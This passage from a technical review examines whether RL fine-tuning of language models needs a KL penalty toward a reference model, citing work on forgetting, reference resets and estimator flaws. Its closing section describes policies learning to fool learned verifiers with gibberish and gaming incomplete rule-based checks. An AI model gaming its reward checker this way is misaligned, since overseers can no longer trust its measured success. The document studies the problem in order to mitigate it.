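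Some of those changes address problems that a reference model might otherwise have prevented. The researchers noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition. They changed the loss so that every token counts equally, which allows the probability of long, bad responses to fall faster. They also subtracted reward from responses near the length limit. Neither change adds an entropy bonus, so training without a reference model can leave the policy with no explicit regulariser towards any prior.

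### Staying close without a penalty

On-policy training, in which the policy learns from its own current responses, tends to stay near its starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain this for the case where a correct response gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. Sampling from a policy and keeping only the correct responses gives the always-correct distribution closest to that policy in KL divergence. If the starting model is correct 10% of the time, this distribution is only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats away. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model.

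Once every response is correct, no further change to the policy can raise a checkable reward, but a learned reward usually ranks one response above all the others, and without a penalty the optimal policy produces only that one. If the starting model gave that response a log-probability of −60, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting model would be 60 nats. This helps explain why on-policy sampling did not prevent the entropy runs from failing.

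Even with a checkable reward, ordinary gradient steps may not find the policy closest to the starting one. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong answer has 60%. The closest policy with 99% accuracy keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the correct answers, giving them 74% and 25%. If each answer has a separate logit and training follows the exact gradient, they instead have 95% and 4% when accuracy reaches 99%. This happens because each correct answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the more common answer gains faster. The trained policy is still near the starting one, with a KL divergence of 1.02 nats compared with 0.86 for the closest policy, but the less common correct answer has fallen from 10% to 4%.

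DAPO reports this kind of narrowing in practice. With the usual 20% clipping range, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without being clipped. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept the policy's responses more varied.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much models forget when they learn a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a binary reward and no KL penalty left performance on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to the same level on the new task caused substantial forgetting.

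Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from learning a distribution close to the starting model's, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

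On the chemistry questions, the researchers also compared SimPO with an on-policy method that learns only from correct responses. The on-policy method stayed almost as close to the starting model as GRPO did, while SimPO moved much further and resembled supervised fine-tuning. So penalising bad responses does not explain why the policy stayed close. But SimPO's rejected responses came from another model, and the loss given in the paper does not divide by length. The result mainly concerns training on other models' text, and SimPO might stay closer when the pairs come from its own starting model.

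*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the lower forgetting to on-policy data instead of KL regularisation. Generating new responses at every epoch substantially reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning on responses from the initial policy alone was not enough. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has established whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

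### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, instead keeps the KL penalty when training on checkable rewards. It accepts that dropping the penalty may suit a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. But its 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and the report found that a small penalty kept responses varied and training stable. The coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats gives a penalty of only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

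Over a long run, even this KL penalty came to dominate the loss and slow learning. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. If each stage reaches its optimum, the first gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Using this as the next reference gives π_ref·exp(2r/β), so k stages are equivalent to one stage with a penalty coefficient of β/k. After enough resets, the original reference has almost no influence.

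Training does not follow this formula exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with single-stage training on a learned reward. Both methods achieved similar learned rewards, as the formula predicts, but resets achieved significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the gain to the training path, since the two methods have the same optimum.

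NVIDIA's model improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. The researchers also changed the data, the rewards and the number of samples between stages, so these gains do not measure the effect of the penalty or the resets. In the third stage, the model began repeating its answers without stopping despite the penalty, so the researchers subtracted reward from responses that did not end properly.

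### Recent practice and imperfect checkers

Developers now choose the KL penalty to suit the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that training on mathematics can work better with a weak penalty or none. It also corrects a common estimator of the KL divergence. If a token's probability is 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, the estimator's gradient pushes the token up with a weight of 99, and this weight grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero. DeepSeek found that such updates could make training unstable. Some of the improvement that others saw after dropping the penalty may therefore have come from no longer using this flawed estimator.

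Papers from 2026 also differ on whether to include a KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective without a KL term on problems whose answers a program can check, and *DeepTool* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero for reasoning with tools. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science, keeps the penalty to prevent the model's language and formatting from deteriorating. For RLHF with a learned reward, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical.

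Learned and checkable rewards are not always clearly distinct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a proof-checking model without a KL penalty, although another language model judged its work. This can be risky because the policy may learn to fool the model that judges it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers to mathematics problems. The verifier did well on a fixed test, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgements. The policy had learned to fool it, mostly with single symbols or gibberish. A rule-based verifier did not have this problem in the same experiment.

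Rules can also be incomplete. For example, a program can confirm that an essay has three paragraphs without checking that it discusses the right subject. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to fix this by adding a reward model or a language model that checks whether the response does what the user wanted. These additions use some of the memory and computation that developers save by dropping the reference model.

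A KL penalty only partly protects against a faulty checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that staying close to the reference model limits how much more often the policy can fool the checker. If the reference model fools it in 1% of responses, the policy must diverge by at least 1.6 nats to fool it in 50%, so only a tight limit on divergence would prevent that increase. The penalty also depends only on the two models' probabilities, so it is the same whether the responses that become more likely are correct or merely fool the checker.
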